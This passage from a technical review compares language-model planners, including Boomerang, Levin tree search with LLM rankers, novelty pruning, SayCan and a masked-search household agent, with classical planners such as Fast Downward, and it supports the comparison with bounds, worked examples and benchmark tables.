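Of the 600 problems, 312 need at least eight actions, which is deeper than breadth-first Tree of Interaction could search. It could therefore solve at most 48% of the problems, and it solved 29%. Keeping more states makes the search even shallower. In a trial on ten problems, it solved three problems when it kept two states, and two problems when it kept three or five states.

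The tree search in the table also had a limit of ten iterations per problem, and its advantage disappeared at ten actions. *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* suggests that this fixed limit may put long plans at a disadvantage.

The query limit explains fewer of the depth-first version's failures. That search uses two queries per action, so it can reach ten actions deep if it never backtracks, which is enough for 92% of the problems. It solved only 37%, so many of its failures must come from poor choices and ratings.

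The coarse ratings may have contributed, because the search has little basis for choosing between states when most are rated "maybe". In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested language models that wrote database queries and programs to solve arithmetic problems. They examined 25 cases in which repeatedly correcting a whole answer worked and tree search failed, and in 12 of them the search had chosen wrongly between partial answers with equal scores. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods, and it needed a judge with at least 90% accuracy to beat them.

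### When queries are almost free

Fast Downward can solve these problems, but the query limit kept its scores to 5% in Logistics and 13% in Grippers. Its best configurations averaged 82 queries in Logistics and 112 in Grippers.

This many queries take little time in the PDDL domains, where the world model was PDDLGym, a program that turns PDDL files into interactive environments. In *PDDLGym*, Silver and Chitnis (2020) measured about 7,000 actions per second in Blocksworld and 319 in Gripper on a laptop. Even at the slower speed, 112 queries take about a third of a second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that none of their world models was slow to run, but expect the same trends where queries take longer.

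They also count the two planners' work differently. GPT-4 Turbo can work through any number of states before it writes a plan, and only checking the plan uses queries, while every state that Fast Downward generates counts. But with the PDDL files, Fast Downward could also find a complete plan internally and then query only the actions in it, none of which would fail in these domains. Boomerang's real advantage is that it works without a formal description of the rules, as its results in Robotouille show.

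With a time limit instead of a query limit, the classical planner solves more problems. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 180 seconds for each of 102 Blocksworld problems. Fast Downward, the classical planner, solved 87. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, solved 65 when it wrote whole plans and started afresh after each failure, with no error report. It solved 68 when it chose one action at a time with a PDDL tool that listed the applicable actions, computed each new state and could reset to the initial state.

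A difference of three problems in a single run could easily be chance, and the step-by-step method used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem. The model also gave up on six problems as unsolvable, four of which it had solved by writing whole plans. Göbel and colleagues point out that the tool confirms whether an action is possible but not whether it brings the goal closer. They propose including a heuristic's estimate of the distance to the goal in the tool's replies. The language model did solve some problems that the planner, Fast Downward, did not, though: five of the 15 on which it ran out of time, by one method or the other.

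### Boomerang on long problems

Boomerang has trouble with memory as well. On problems that took many attempts, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues often saw it propose action sequences that had already failed. The reports from early attempts were still in the prompt, but the model seemed to overlook them as the prompt grew. The problem is worse in domains with many objects or actions, because each report is longer.

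These repetitions also undermine the paper's theoretical case for Boomerang, which treats the language model as if it did posterior sampling. A planner of that kind keeps a probability for every possible set of rules, updates the probabilities after each query, draws one set at random and follows the best plan under it. For such a planner, the expected number of impossible actions it tries in *T* attempts is at most of the order of

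τ √(*SAT* log(*SAT*))

where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and τ the length of the longest path. A posterior sampler would not propose a plan containing an action that it had already seen fail in the same state, because no remaining set of rules would allow it.

The bound is also very loose. Blocksworld with four blocks has 125 states and 32 actions. If τ is 12, the bound after six attempts is about 5,900, ignoring the constant factor. But Boomerang stops checking a plan at its first impossible action, so six attempts can include at most six impossible actions.

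## How ranking quality determines the number of model calls

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search, which follows an action ranking, and proved an upper limit on how many states it expands before it finds a plan. The limit depends only on the length of the plan and the probabilities that the ranker gives to the actions in the plan. If one model call ranks all the actions in a state, the same limit applies to the number of model calls. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon) used a language model as the ranker.

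### The priority and the bound

Levin tree search gives each partial plan the cost

cost = *d* / π

where *d* is the number of actions in the partial plan and π is the product of their probabilities. It always expands the partial plan with the lowest cost. With the probabilities from the ferry example, boarding car1 costs 1/0.8 = 1.25 and sailing away empty costs 1/0.2 = 5. Boarding and then sailing costs 2/0.72 = 2.8, so the search continues with that plan.

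Without the depth in the formula, the search could follow an endless path forever. Suppose one first action has probability 0.5 and leads to an endless path on which every further action has probability 1. The product stays at 0.5, so a search ordered by the product alone would never reach a goal with a product of 0.25. In Levin tree search, each further action on the endless path adds 2 to the cost. If the goal is two actions deep, it costs 8, so the search leaves the endless path after about four actions.

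The bound is

expansions before the goal ≤ *d*(goal) / π(goal)

and the proof is short:

1. Costs never fall along a path, because each action adds 1 to the depth and multiplies the product by at most 1. If the goal has cost *c*, every state that the search expands before it therefore costs at most *c*, so its depth is at most *c* × π.
2. The expanded states form a tree, and each of them lies on a path from the initial state to one of the tree's leaves. The number of expansions is therefore at most the sum of the leaves' depths. (The initial state is one extra, but the goal itself doesn't count.)
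3. By step 1, that sum is at most *c* times the sum of the leaves' products.
4. The leaves' products add up to at most 1, because the actions in each state share a total probability of 1. The number of expansions is therefore at most *c*.

Orseau and Lelis (2021) showed in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* that no algorithm can do much better in general. For any ranker and search algorithm, they construct a problem that takes almost as many expansions as the limit allows. But on a particular problem, the limit may be higher than necessary. If a ranker gives a probability of 0.8 to each of the six right actions in the two-car ferry problem, the limit is 23 expansions, but the problem has only 16 states.

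### What ranking errors cost over 20 actions

| Probabilities of the 20 right actions | Product | Limit on expansions |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.12 | 165 |
| All 0.8 | 0.012 | 1,735 |
| One 0.01, the others 0.9 | 0.0014 | 14,800 |
| All 0.5 | 0.00000095 | 21 million |

Lowering the probability of all 20 right actions from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the limit about ten times as high. Lowering just one of them to 0.01 makes it 90 times as high, about the same as lowering all 20 to 0.72. One confident mistake can therefore raise the limit more than moderate uncertainty at every step, although a probability of 0.5 at every step raises it far more than either.

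Orseau and colleagues' results on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares, were similarly uneven. Levin tree search, using a small neural network to rank the moves, solved all 1,000 levels with 6.6 million expansions, while the planner LAMA needed 3.15 million. Two levels accounted for more than half of Levin tree search's expansions. On the other 998, it needed only about 2.7 million and LAMA about 3.1 million. Orseau and colleagues think the two levels took so many expansions because the network had learned only from the easier levels.

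A mistake early in the path can also lead to more expansions than a late one. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) replaces the cost *d*/π with the sum of 1/π over all the states on the path, which gives a tighter limit on expansions. When all 20 actions have probability 0.9, the limit is 73. It rises to about 6,500 if the first action has probability 0.01 instead, but only to about 800 if the last one does. The early mistake lowers π for every later state on the path, while the late one lowers it only for the final state.

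Chat models may be especially prone to confident mistakes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that training a text predictor to be an assistant makes its next-token probabilities much less reliable. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect reliable probabilities from ordinary next-token training, but not from reinforcement learning or models that reason before they answer.

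### Raising the temperature

A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, τ, and converts the results into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. If two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at τ = 1, they have 0.75 and 0.25 at τ = 2.

This improves a very bad ranking but worsens a good one. Orseau and colleagues tested another remedy for near-zero probabilities, which is to mix a little of the uniform distribution into the ranking. The table compares the two remedies for the 20-action plan, assuming two applicable actions in every state.

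| Probabilities of the right actions | Limit, unchanged | Limit at τ = 2 | Limit with 1% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 165 | 6,307 | 180 |
| All 0.8 | 1,735 | 66,500 | 1,870 |
| One 0.01, the others 0.9 | 14,800 | 51,800 | 10,800 |
| One 0.0001, the others 0.9 | 1.48 million | 478,000 | 31,600 |

Mixing in uniform noise is the better remedy here because it hardly changes the good probabilities. In Sokoban, 1% noise reduced total expansions from 6.6 million to 5.0 million, with more expansions on easy levels and fewer on hard ones.

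Pendurkar and Sharon analyse temperature for a "sufficiently accurate" model, in which each right token scores at least as high as the probability-weighted average of all tokens. Their theorem gives only an upper bound on how fast the limit changes with temperature, but the accuracy condition implies that the limit rises, because a token with an above-average score loses probability as the temperature increases.

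### Why an average has no such limit

SimPlan's average of log probabilities does not have this guarantee because it can improve as a plan grows, so the first step of the proof fails. Suppose the right first action has probability 0.01, and a wrong one leads to a long path on which every action has probability 0.9. The average cost of the wrong path stays at 0.105 however long it gets, while the right action costs 4.6. The search keeps exploring states reached through the wrong action until no new ones have a lower cost than the right action. In Levin tree search, the right action costs 100, and the wrong path exceeds that after 17 actions.

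Researchers in text generation met the same problem earlier. *When to Finish?* (2018) points out that dividing a sentence's score by its length invalidates a search's proof of optimality, because a longer continuation may score better.

*BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) searches for mathematical proofs using a language model to propose steps and the proof checker Lean to carry them out. It divides the summed log probability by *L*^α, where *L* is the number of steps. Setting α to 0 gives the plain sum, 1 gives the average, and values in between give a compromise. The plain sum penalizes long proofs, but this matters less when the model gives the right steps high probabilities. *BFS-Prover* used the plain sum while training the model over several rounds, and the average length of the proofs it found still grew from 10.2 steps in an early round to 16.7 in a later one.

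### A language model as the ranker

Pendurkar and Sharon's system has no external world model. The language model writes up to three possible next steps, or "thoughts", for each state, and the program removes duplicates. The cost formula uses the product of a thought's token probabilities as the thought's probability, so the model does not have to rate each thought separately. The search stops at the first state where the model's output marks the plan as finished or the plan reaches the maximum length.

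The experiments tested four small open models on Blocksworld, PrOntoQA and a sorting task. The Blocksworld problems were grouped by the length of their shortest plan. PrOntoQA questions take three to five steps of deduction, and the sorting task involves ordering five numbers by swapping pairs. The main baseline was guided depth-first search, which follows the best-rated branch to its end before trying another. Each method had a fixed budget of thoughts, and a thought counted twice if the model also had to rate it. For the comparison below, the budget was set just high enough for depth-first search to reach a terminal state on every problem.

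Each cell gives the percentage that Levin tree search solved, followed by the percentage for depth-first search.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 actions | 8.9 / 8.9 | 15.5 / 11.1 | 33.3 / 20.0 | 31.1 / 26.7 |
| Blocksworld, 4 actions | 2.4 / 2.4 | 14.3 / 9.5 | 28.6 / 19.0 | 11.9 / 10.7 |
| Blocksworld, 6 actions | 0 / 0 | 3.9 / 3.3 | 17.8 / 9.2 | 6.6 / 2.0 |
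| Blocksworld, 8 actions | 0 / 0 | 1.3 / 0 | 10.6 / 4.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 |
| Blocksworld, 10 actions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8.0 / 7.1 | 1.8 / 0.9 |
| Blocksworld, 12 actions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sorting | 5 / 2 | 20 / 15 | 47 / 47 | 26 / 22 |
| PrOntoQA | 18.6 / 15.6 | 27.8 / 18.8 | 70.4 / 49.0 | 21.6 / 12.8 |

Levin tree search was never worse in this comparison. The PrOntoQA results are the strongest evidence because they come from 500 questions, while the percentages for the shortest Blocksworld problems appear to come from only 45 problems. When Pendurkar and Sharon varied the budget, depth-first search was slightly ahead only on four-action problems with a budget of 15. Beam search matched Levin tree search on two-action problems but fell behind on longer ones because it expands three states at every depth.

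Another experiment varied the temperature in the cost formula while keeping it at 0.8 for writing the thoughts. On four-action problems with the 3B model, the planner solved the most problems in five seconds at a temperature of 0.01, about 4.5%, but only about 8.5% in 20 seconds. In 20 seconds it solved 10.5% to 12% at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, and only about 2% at a temperature of 2. There were only about 84 such problems, so the low and middle temperatures differ by two or three problems.

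Accuracy is low throughout, which is consistent with the bound because it limits only the number of expansions needed to reach the first terminal state, and that state may be the end of an invalid plan. Confidence in a wrong answer lowers the limit. For example, if the model writes one impossible action and then declares the plan finished, each with probability 0.9, the limit is two expansions. On two-action problems, the 3B model stopped improving at a budget of 15 thoughts because the search had by then reached and accepted a terminal state on every problem.

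Sampling also weakens the guarantee because the right action may never be sampled. If that action has probability 0.01, the chance that it is among three sampled thoughts is about 3%. When it is missing, the search cannot find a plan that needs it, however large the budget. Pendurkar and Sharon therefore state their bound only for terminal states in the sampled tree. A higher sampling temperature makes the action more likely to appear, but it also produces more bad thoughts.

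### With a complete list of applicable actions

If a planning tool supplies every applicable action and checks the goal, the original bound applies to the whole tree, and the path to the first state the tool accepts is a valid plan. An action the model rates 0.01 is still in the queue, although reaching it takes many model calls.

The complete list also changes whether the program should rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Pendurkar and Sharon advise against doing this with sampled thoughts. Three equally unlikely thoughts would each get one third, and the search might prefer them to better ones elsewhere. With a complete list, no options are missing, and the search can hardly do without rescaling. In the ferry example, rescaling raised the probability of the text `board car1 loc1` from 0.04 to 0.8. If a plan needs six correct actions, the limit is about 1.5 billion expansions when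 each has a probability of 0.04, and 23 when each has 0.8. Rescaling still discards some information, because the new probabilities don't show whether the model originally gave every listed action a tiny probability.

The wording of actions also affects their ranking. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a theorem prover that samples actions and counts how often each one comes up. It doesn't use the probabilities of whole phrases because they penalise actions that the model could word in several ways.

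An exact record of the state lets the search skip repeated states. Orseau and colleagues skip a state only if the search has already expanded it by a path with at least as high a product and the ranking depends on the state alone. These conditions preserve the bound. For example, in a tree with two actions per state, where one always leads back to the start, skipping repeated states leaves about 40 of the roughly two million action sequences up to 20 actions long.

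A tool with a formal model can also supply a classical heuristic. Orseau and Lelis multiply the cost by a factor that grows with the estimated effort remaining to reach the goal. A perfect heuristic can keep the search short even when the ranking is useless. For a goal 20 actions deep, with both actions always at 0.5, it reduces the limit from more than 20 million expansions to 21. Orseau and Lelis trained neural networks to provide both the ranking and the heuristic. The combination did well on three kinds of puzzle, while each of the other algorithms did poorly on at least one.

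Intermediate goals help for a similar reason. If each action in a 20-action plan has probability 0.8, the limit is 1,735 expansions. Splitting the plan into two ten-action searches reduces the combined limit to 186, but recognising the halfway state is difficult. The 2024 version of the algorithm divides its effort among searches that start from different states, giving more to those whose starting states appear to show progress, for example by achieving a landmark.

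### Pruning states that are not novel

A search can also save model calls by discarding states, regardless of their rank. In classical planning, the novelty of a state is the size of the smallest set of facts that are all true in it but were not all true in any earlier state. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) describes the standard method, IW(*k*), a breadth-first search that discards every state whose novelty is greater than *k*. With *N* possible facts, IW(*k*) expands at most on the order of *N*^*k* states, and this limit does not depend on any ranking.

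In the ferry problem, boarding car1 produces a state of novelty 1 because car1 has never been aboard before, and so does sailing to loc2 with an empty ferry because the ferry has never been there. Sailing to loc2 with car1 aboard then produces a state of novelty 2, since car1 has already been aboard and the ferry has already been at loc2, but not at the same time. IW(1) would discard this state, which the shortest plan reaches at its second step, so a low threshold can remove every solution.

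Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, use Qwen3 14B to judge whether a new state is novel. The prompt contains the new state and a list of earlier states, and the model answers yes or no. The same model proposes the actions, predicts their results and checks the goal, so this system has no external world model either.

With reasoning enabled, the model made the right pruning decision in all 50 ordinary test cases, but most of the states to be discarded in those cases were exact duplicates. When Hamm and Ajanovic tested the model only on states that were not duplicates but exceeded the novelty threshold, it got at most one of 50 right. A planner can find duplicates by comparing states, without calling a model.

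The full system used depth-first search on 50 problems in each domain. In the table, "one prompt" means the model proposed an action and its result together, and "two prompts" means it proposed them in separate prompts.

| Setting | Solved, no pruning | Solved, pruning | Tokens per problem, no pruning | Tokens per problem, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, reasoning, one prompt | 47 | 42 | 330,000 | 18,000 |
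| Blocksworld, reasoning, two prompts | 45 | 33 | 686,000 | 43,000 |
| Blocksworld, no reasoning, two prompts | 7 | 5 | 438,000 | 1,038,000 |
| Logistics, reasoning, one prompt | 47 | 48 | 69,000 | 9,000 |
| Competition mathematics, reasoning, one prompt | 38 | 42 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Hamm and Ajanovic report tokens and states, not model calls. Pruning adds a novelty question for each new state, so it saves tokens only if it removes enough of the tree. In their Blocksworld tests, the tree had two branches per state and up to eight levels, so discarding one state at the first level could avoid generating up to 254 states below it. In the best case, pruning cut token use by 95%, but five fewer problems were solved. Where the model already planned badly, the extra questions could more than double token use. Without a search tree, GPT-5 solved all the Blocksworld problems they gave it.

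## Household agents: what happens when the world model must be learned or observed

A classical planner starts from a complete list of facts, but a household robot has to find out where the wineglass is and whether the dishwasher is open. Often nobody has written down the preconditions of its actions either. Researchers first filled these gaps with learned estimates or a language model's guesses. A system from August 2026 instead keeps an exact PDDL model of the actions and uses a model that can process images to observe the starting state.

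### Learned estimates of what is possible

SayCan, the method behind Ahn and colleagues' kitchen robot, scores each skill by multiplying the probability that the language model gives to the skill's name by an estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed from the current state. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, then repeats the process. Google's *Towards Helpful Robots* reports that this nearly halved errors compared with language models that lacked such estimates.

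Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks for a Coke can and the robot cannot see one. The language model scores "pick up the Coke can" 0.5 and "find a Coke can" 0.3, and their estimated chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a can first. But if the language model had scored them 0.9 and 0.05, the products would be 0.09 and 0.045, and the robot would try to pick up a can that isn't there. This can happen because SayCan only lowers the score of an inapplicable action, whereas a PDDL tool removes it from the list. The estimated chances can also be wrong, because the robot learns them by trial and error. SayCan does not predict the state a skill leads to, so it cannot compare sequences of actions before it acts.

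*SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) added a third score for how much an action helps to reach the goal. It uses two small models trained on expert plans. "Can" estimates whether an action is feasible, and "Pay" estimates its payoff, which is highest for the last action of a plan and shrinks with each step before it. The system multiplies both by the language model's probability and keeps the three best partial plans. In BabyAI, a grid of rooms with keys and locked doors, the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna solved 62 of 100 tasks when it chose each action by its own probabilities, 81 with Can, and 88 with both scores.

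Can doesn't quite learn preconditions, though. Its training examples label the expert's next action as feasible and actions from other points in the same plan as infeasible. If two blocks are on the table and the expert picks up the red one first, picking up the blue one is labelled infeasible, although the robot could do it. Learned scores can also fail on unfamiliar objects, whereas a PDDL precondition applies to a block of any colour. Hazra and colleagues tested a task about putting blocks into bowls in new situations, such as with unseen colours. The language model Flan-T5 solved 94 of 100 problems alone, but only 26 with Can and 18 with both scores.

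### Guessing where things are

*Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (Zhao, Lee and Hsu, 2023) deals with objects that the agent has not seen yet. Its system, LLM-MCTS, asks GPT-3.5 several times where each object is likely to be and turns the answers into probabilities. If seven of ten answers put an apple in the fridge and three put it on the kitchen table, the fridge gets 0.7 and the table gets 0.3. Every other place gets at least 0.001, in case the model is wrong. If the agent looks in both places and doesn't find the apple, their probabilities drop to zero and the remaining places become equally likely. Monte Carlo tree search plans with these probabilities, and the language model also suggests which actions to try.

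In one failed run, the agent had to put an apple in the fridge. The model predicted that the apple was on a coffee table or a nightstand, so the agent went to the living room and the bedroom before the kitchen. A classical PDDL planner could not have planned this task, because it needs the apple's location in its problem file instead of guessing it.

Zhao and colleagues attribute most failures to the suggested actions. GPT-3.5 proposed walking to a fork that was not in view, and the program replaced this with the most similar valid action, walking to a knife. The agent then walked to the knife repeatedly.

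### Looking before planning

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, separate finding out the facts from planning with them. Their agent uses Qwen3.5, an open vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. It explores a simulated home as follows:

1. A control program lists the available skills, such as going to an object, opening a container or looking around.
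2. The model receives a first-person image, the objects to find and the facts so far. It proposes new facts and picks a skill.
3. The simulator carries out the skill and reports whether it worked.
4. The control program updates the record. It accepts an object's location only if several viewpoints support it or a physical test succeeds, such as briefly picking the object up.
5. The agent repeats this until the record contains everything the goal requires, the model decides to stop, or the steps run out.

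One task is to put a wineglass in the dishwasher. After the agent explores, the record shows that the glass is on the kitchen table, the dishwasher is closed and the agent's hand is empty. These facts become the starting state of a PDDL problem. A fixed program reads the goal from the benchmark's annotation, and the PDDL domain file contains the rules for the actions, so the model supplies neither.

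The same model then plans without any images, and the agent carries out the finished plan from beginning to end without replanning.

### Blocking words that cannot lead to an applicable action

In most of the hybrids described so far, a language model rates or chooses complete actions. This agent applies the list of applicable actions while the model is writing. Let *s* be the current state and *u* the part of an action that the model has written so far. The permitted next tokens are

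C(*s*, *u*) = {*v* : the text *u* followed by *v* begins the name of an action applicable in *s*}

The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

*p*′(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / (sum of *p* over all tokens in C(*s*, *u*))

When the model completes an action, the PDDL model computes the new state, and the set of permitted tokens changes with it.

Suppose the agent has picked up the wineglass and walked to the dishwasher, which is still closed. The paper's appendix gives an example in which an agent without a planning tool tries to put the glass in at this point, and the simulator rejects the action. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, masking has this effect:

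| Next word | Model's probability | Can it begin an applicable action? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `putin` | 0.60 | no, the dishwasher is closed | 0 |
| `open` | 0.30 | yes | 0.83 |
| `walk` | 0.06 | yes | 0.17 |
| `grab` | 0.04 | no, the hand is full | 0 |

After `open`, the only permitted word is `dishwasher`. Every plan the language model writes is therefore executable under the PDDL model, for the same reason that other hybrids are sound.

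However, masking one token at a time can change the model's ranking of actions. For example, a model might give `open fridge` a probability of 0.29, `open dishwasher` 0.01 and `walk kitchentable` 0.10 when the fridge is out of reach. The word `open` has a total probability of 0.30, so it gets 0.75 after masking. The next word then has to be `dishwasher`. As a result, `open dishwasher` becomes three times as likely as `walk kitchentable`, although it was originally a tenth as likely. Scoring complete actions, as SimPlan does, avoids this problem.

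*Meta-Ctrl* (2026), on robot plans, describes a more serious version of this problem, in which a mask permits a token from which no valid completion exists. It builds on a method that instead weights each token by the estimated probability that a valid completion follows. The household agent cannot get stuck partway through an action, because every sequence of tokens the mask permits is the start of an applicable action. However, the mask does not prevent the agent from choosing an action that leads to a dead end later in the plan.

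The prompt also still describes the starting state as the plan grows. The tool's record of the current state affects the model only through the mask, so the model has to infer what has changed. SimPlan's ranker did much worse when it had to do this. The household agent is partly protected because its search also evaluates states with a classical heuristic.

### One action through the tree search

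Monte Carlo tree search chooses the next token by the highest value of

*Q*(*v*) + *c* × *p*′(*v*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*v*))

where *Q*(*v*) is the value that the search has found so far after choosing *v*, *N* is the number of visits to the current point in the tree, *N*(*v*) is the number of times the search has chosen *v* there, and *c* controls how much it explores. The second term favours tokens that the model considers likely, and shrinks as the search tries them.

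A sequence of actions π that ends in state *s* has the value

*V*(π) = *R* if *s* satisfies the goal, and otherwise −*h*(*s*) − λ × (number of actions in π)

where *R* is a positive reward, *h* estimates the remaining distance to the goal, and λ is a small penalty for each action. The estimate is a weighted average of classical heuristics, including FF's relaxed plan and LM-cut, which gives a lower bound on the cost of a relaxed plan.

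The agent has taken three actions and is at the closed dishwasher. It has two actions left, opening the door and putting the glass in. Suppose λ is 0.1, *c* is 2.5, the current point counts as visited once, and untried words have a *Q* of zero. If the search opens the dishwasher, *h* is 1 and the value is −1 − 0.4 = −1.4. If it walks back to the kitchen table, *h* is 3 and the value is −3.4.

| Round | Score of `open` | Score of `walk` | The search chooses |
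|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 0.42 | `open` |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.59 | `walk` |
| 3 | 0.40 | −3.04 | `open` |

In the first round, the search chooses an action based on the model's probabilities. In the second, it tries `walk` because it has not tried that action before. Walking away has a low value, so the search then returns to `open`, and from there `putin wineglass dishwasher` reaches the goal.

If every permitted token has a positive probability and a finite tree contains a solution, the chance of finding it approaches one as the number of rounds grows. The actual search stops after 250 seconds, so it can miss a solution.

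### The earlier version in Blocksworld

The combination of masking and search comes from *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026), where the starting state was given. The rules in SEM-CTRL form a grammar with logical conditions attached. For example, the grammar permits `pickup red` only when the hand is empty. The search also uses a relaxed-plan heuristic like FF's and a penalty for length.

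On PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters solved 74%, 90% and 97% with SEM-CTRL, compared with 0%, 2% and 23% when they just wrote the most probable plan. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved 98.5% without any tool. The 70B model with SEM-CTRL generated 589 tokens per problem, compared with 1,545 for o4-mini, but checking the grammar's conditions took another 36 seconds per problem on average.

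### Results in two simulated homes

Albinhassan and colleagues tested the household agent on 200 tasks in VirtualHome, such as filling a dishwasher or preparing food, and 134 in ALFWorld, where the agent may also have to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. ALFWorld has more objects of the same kind and more closed containers, so finding the right object is harder.

The main baseline was a direct policy: a vision-language model chose one action at a time based on the latest image and received feedback only on whether the action had worked. Both kinds of agent could take at most 20 steps in VirtualHome and 55 in ALFWorld.

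| Model | VirtualHome, direct | VirtualHome, full agent | ALFWorld, direct | ALFWorld, full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 5.5% | 94.5% | 1.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.0% | 99.5% | 6.0% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62.5% | 99.0% | 26.9% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | not tested | 50.8% | not tested |

The 9B model beat the 27B model by one task in VirtualHome and three in ALFWorld, differences that could easily be due to chance. In VirtualHome, the 4B agent was not significantly better than Gemini.

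The direct policies often failed to adjust after a rejected action. In ALFWorld, the 4B model immediately repeated a rejected action 72% of the time. The 27B model did so only 18% of the time, but it got into a lasting loop on 42.5% of all tasks, for example by alternating between two actions. Larger models chose fewer impossible actions but still did not finish tasks reliably.

The full agent also needed fewer images, because it stops observing its surroundings once it starts planning. With the 27B model, it used an average of 4.8 images in VirtualHome and 3.8 in ALFWorld, compared with 11.0 and 23.2 for Gemini, which chose each action directly.

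This comparison gives the full agent several advantages over the direct policies, which have no control program to check their observations, no PDDL model and no classical heuristic. The tests of planning alone are more informative because every method starts from facts that the same model collected.

### Why ALFWorld needed both the mask and the search

| Planning method | VirtualHome, 27B | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 9B | ALFWorld, 27B |
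|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable plan | 61.0% | 2.4% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| Reasoning before answering | 59.0% | 5.6% | 10.8% | 16.9% |
| Mask alone | 98.5% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 32.3% |
| Search alone | 99.0% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| Mask and search | 99.0% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, either part alone was enough for the 27B model. In ALFWorld, the model solved no more than a third of the tasks with either part alone, but nearly all of them with both.

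With the mask alone, the model writes one action after another and cannot go back. Successful plans in ALFWorld average eight actions. If one bad choice ruins a plan and the model chooses well 87% of the time, it completes an eight-action plan about a third of the time. Successful plans in VirtualHome are shorter, averaging 6.4 actions, but that explains only part of the difference. At 87% per action, the model would still finish only 41% of them, so the individual choices there must also be easier.

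Search alone can return to an earlier choice, but it spends part of its 250 seconds on actions the PDDL model would have ruled out. Adding the mask leaves only executable actions for the heuristic to compare. The result was similar in the earlier Blocksworld tests, where Llama 70B solved 40% of 50 problems with the mask alone, 46% with search alone and 98% with both.

The scores for reasoning may be low partly because the prompt omits the PDDL definitions and describes each action only in a short phrase, such as "hold a nearby object". The model therefore has to infer some rules that the mask enforces exactly. All the models in this comparison were also small, and the paper includes no test of how well a frontier model would plan from the same facts.

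In the efficiency tests, the complete method used as little as a quarter of the tokens used by reasoning and as little as two-thirds of those used by unmasked search.

### When the starting state is wrong

Most of the full agent's remaining failures began before it started planning. Albinhassan and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest stage that prevented success. Of 36 failures in 1,002 runs, 32 occurred because the starting state was wrong or incomplete. In the other four, all in ALFWorld with the 4B model, the state was usable but the search did not reach the goal. Averaged over the three model sizes, 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because of the starting state, and another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed during the search.

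The agent sometimes overlooked small objects, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop. In ALFWorld, it could also search many plausible places and run out of steps before finding the object it needed. If the starting state lacks the fork, no action in the planning problem can involve it, so even a perfect search will not find a plan for moving it.

If the record instead contains a false fact, such as that the dishwasher is open when it is closed, the mask permits `putin wineglass dishwasher`, and the search returns a plan that is valid under the PDDL model but fails in the home. Recomputing the state at every step doesn't help, because the tool starts from the false fact and carries it forward until some action changes it.

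The mask can even prevent the model from correcting such an error. If the record wrongly lists the agent's hand as full, the mask sets the probability of `grab` to zero, however high the model scores it. In SayCan, a mistaken estimate of feasibility only lowers an action's score, so a high probability from the language model can still outweigh it. SayCan also chooses each skill after carrying out the last one, and LLM-MCTS updates its beliefs with each observation. The household agent uses a single description of the home and cannot revise it during the plan.

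Errors in the domain file would be more systematic than an overlooked fork, which spoils one task, because a missing precondition can affect every plan that uses the action. The experiments do not measure such errors because each simulator has fixed rules and a matching domain file. Hazra and colleagues trained Can instead of using a domain file because, they point out, one is hard to obtain for a complex real environment. The classical model also assumes that each action has one certain result, whereas a real robot may drop the glass.

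### How much of the planning the language model does

A language model can help a tree search that has little other guidance. Zhao and colleagues report that LLM-MCTS did much better on complex, unfamiliar tasks than either Monte Carlo tree search or language models alone. *Scalable Task Planning via Large Language Models and Structured World Representations* (2024) also found that plain Monte Carlo tree search became less practical as problems grew and produced much longer plans than prompted models did. But the 2026 agent already has a classical heuristic, so these results do not show what its language model adds.

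The Blocksworld tests of SEM-CTRL offer partial evidence. Albinhassan and colleagues kept the rules, heuristic and search the same and changed only the model.

| Model | Solved, of 50 problems | Average number of complete plans tried |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 76% | 71 |
| Llama 1B, trained on Blocksworld plans | 88% | 13 |
| Llama 70B | 98% | 19 |

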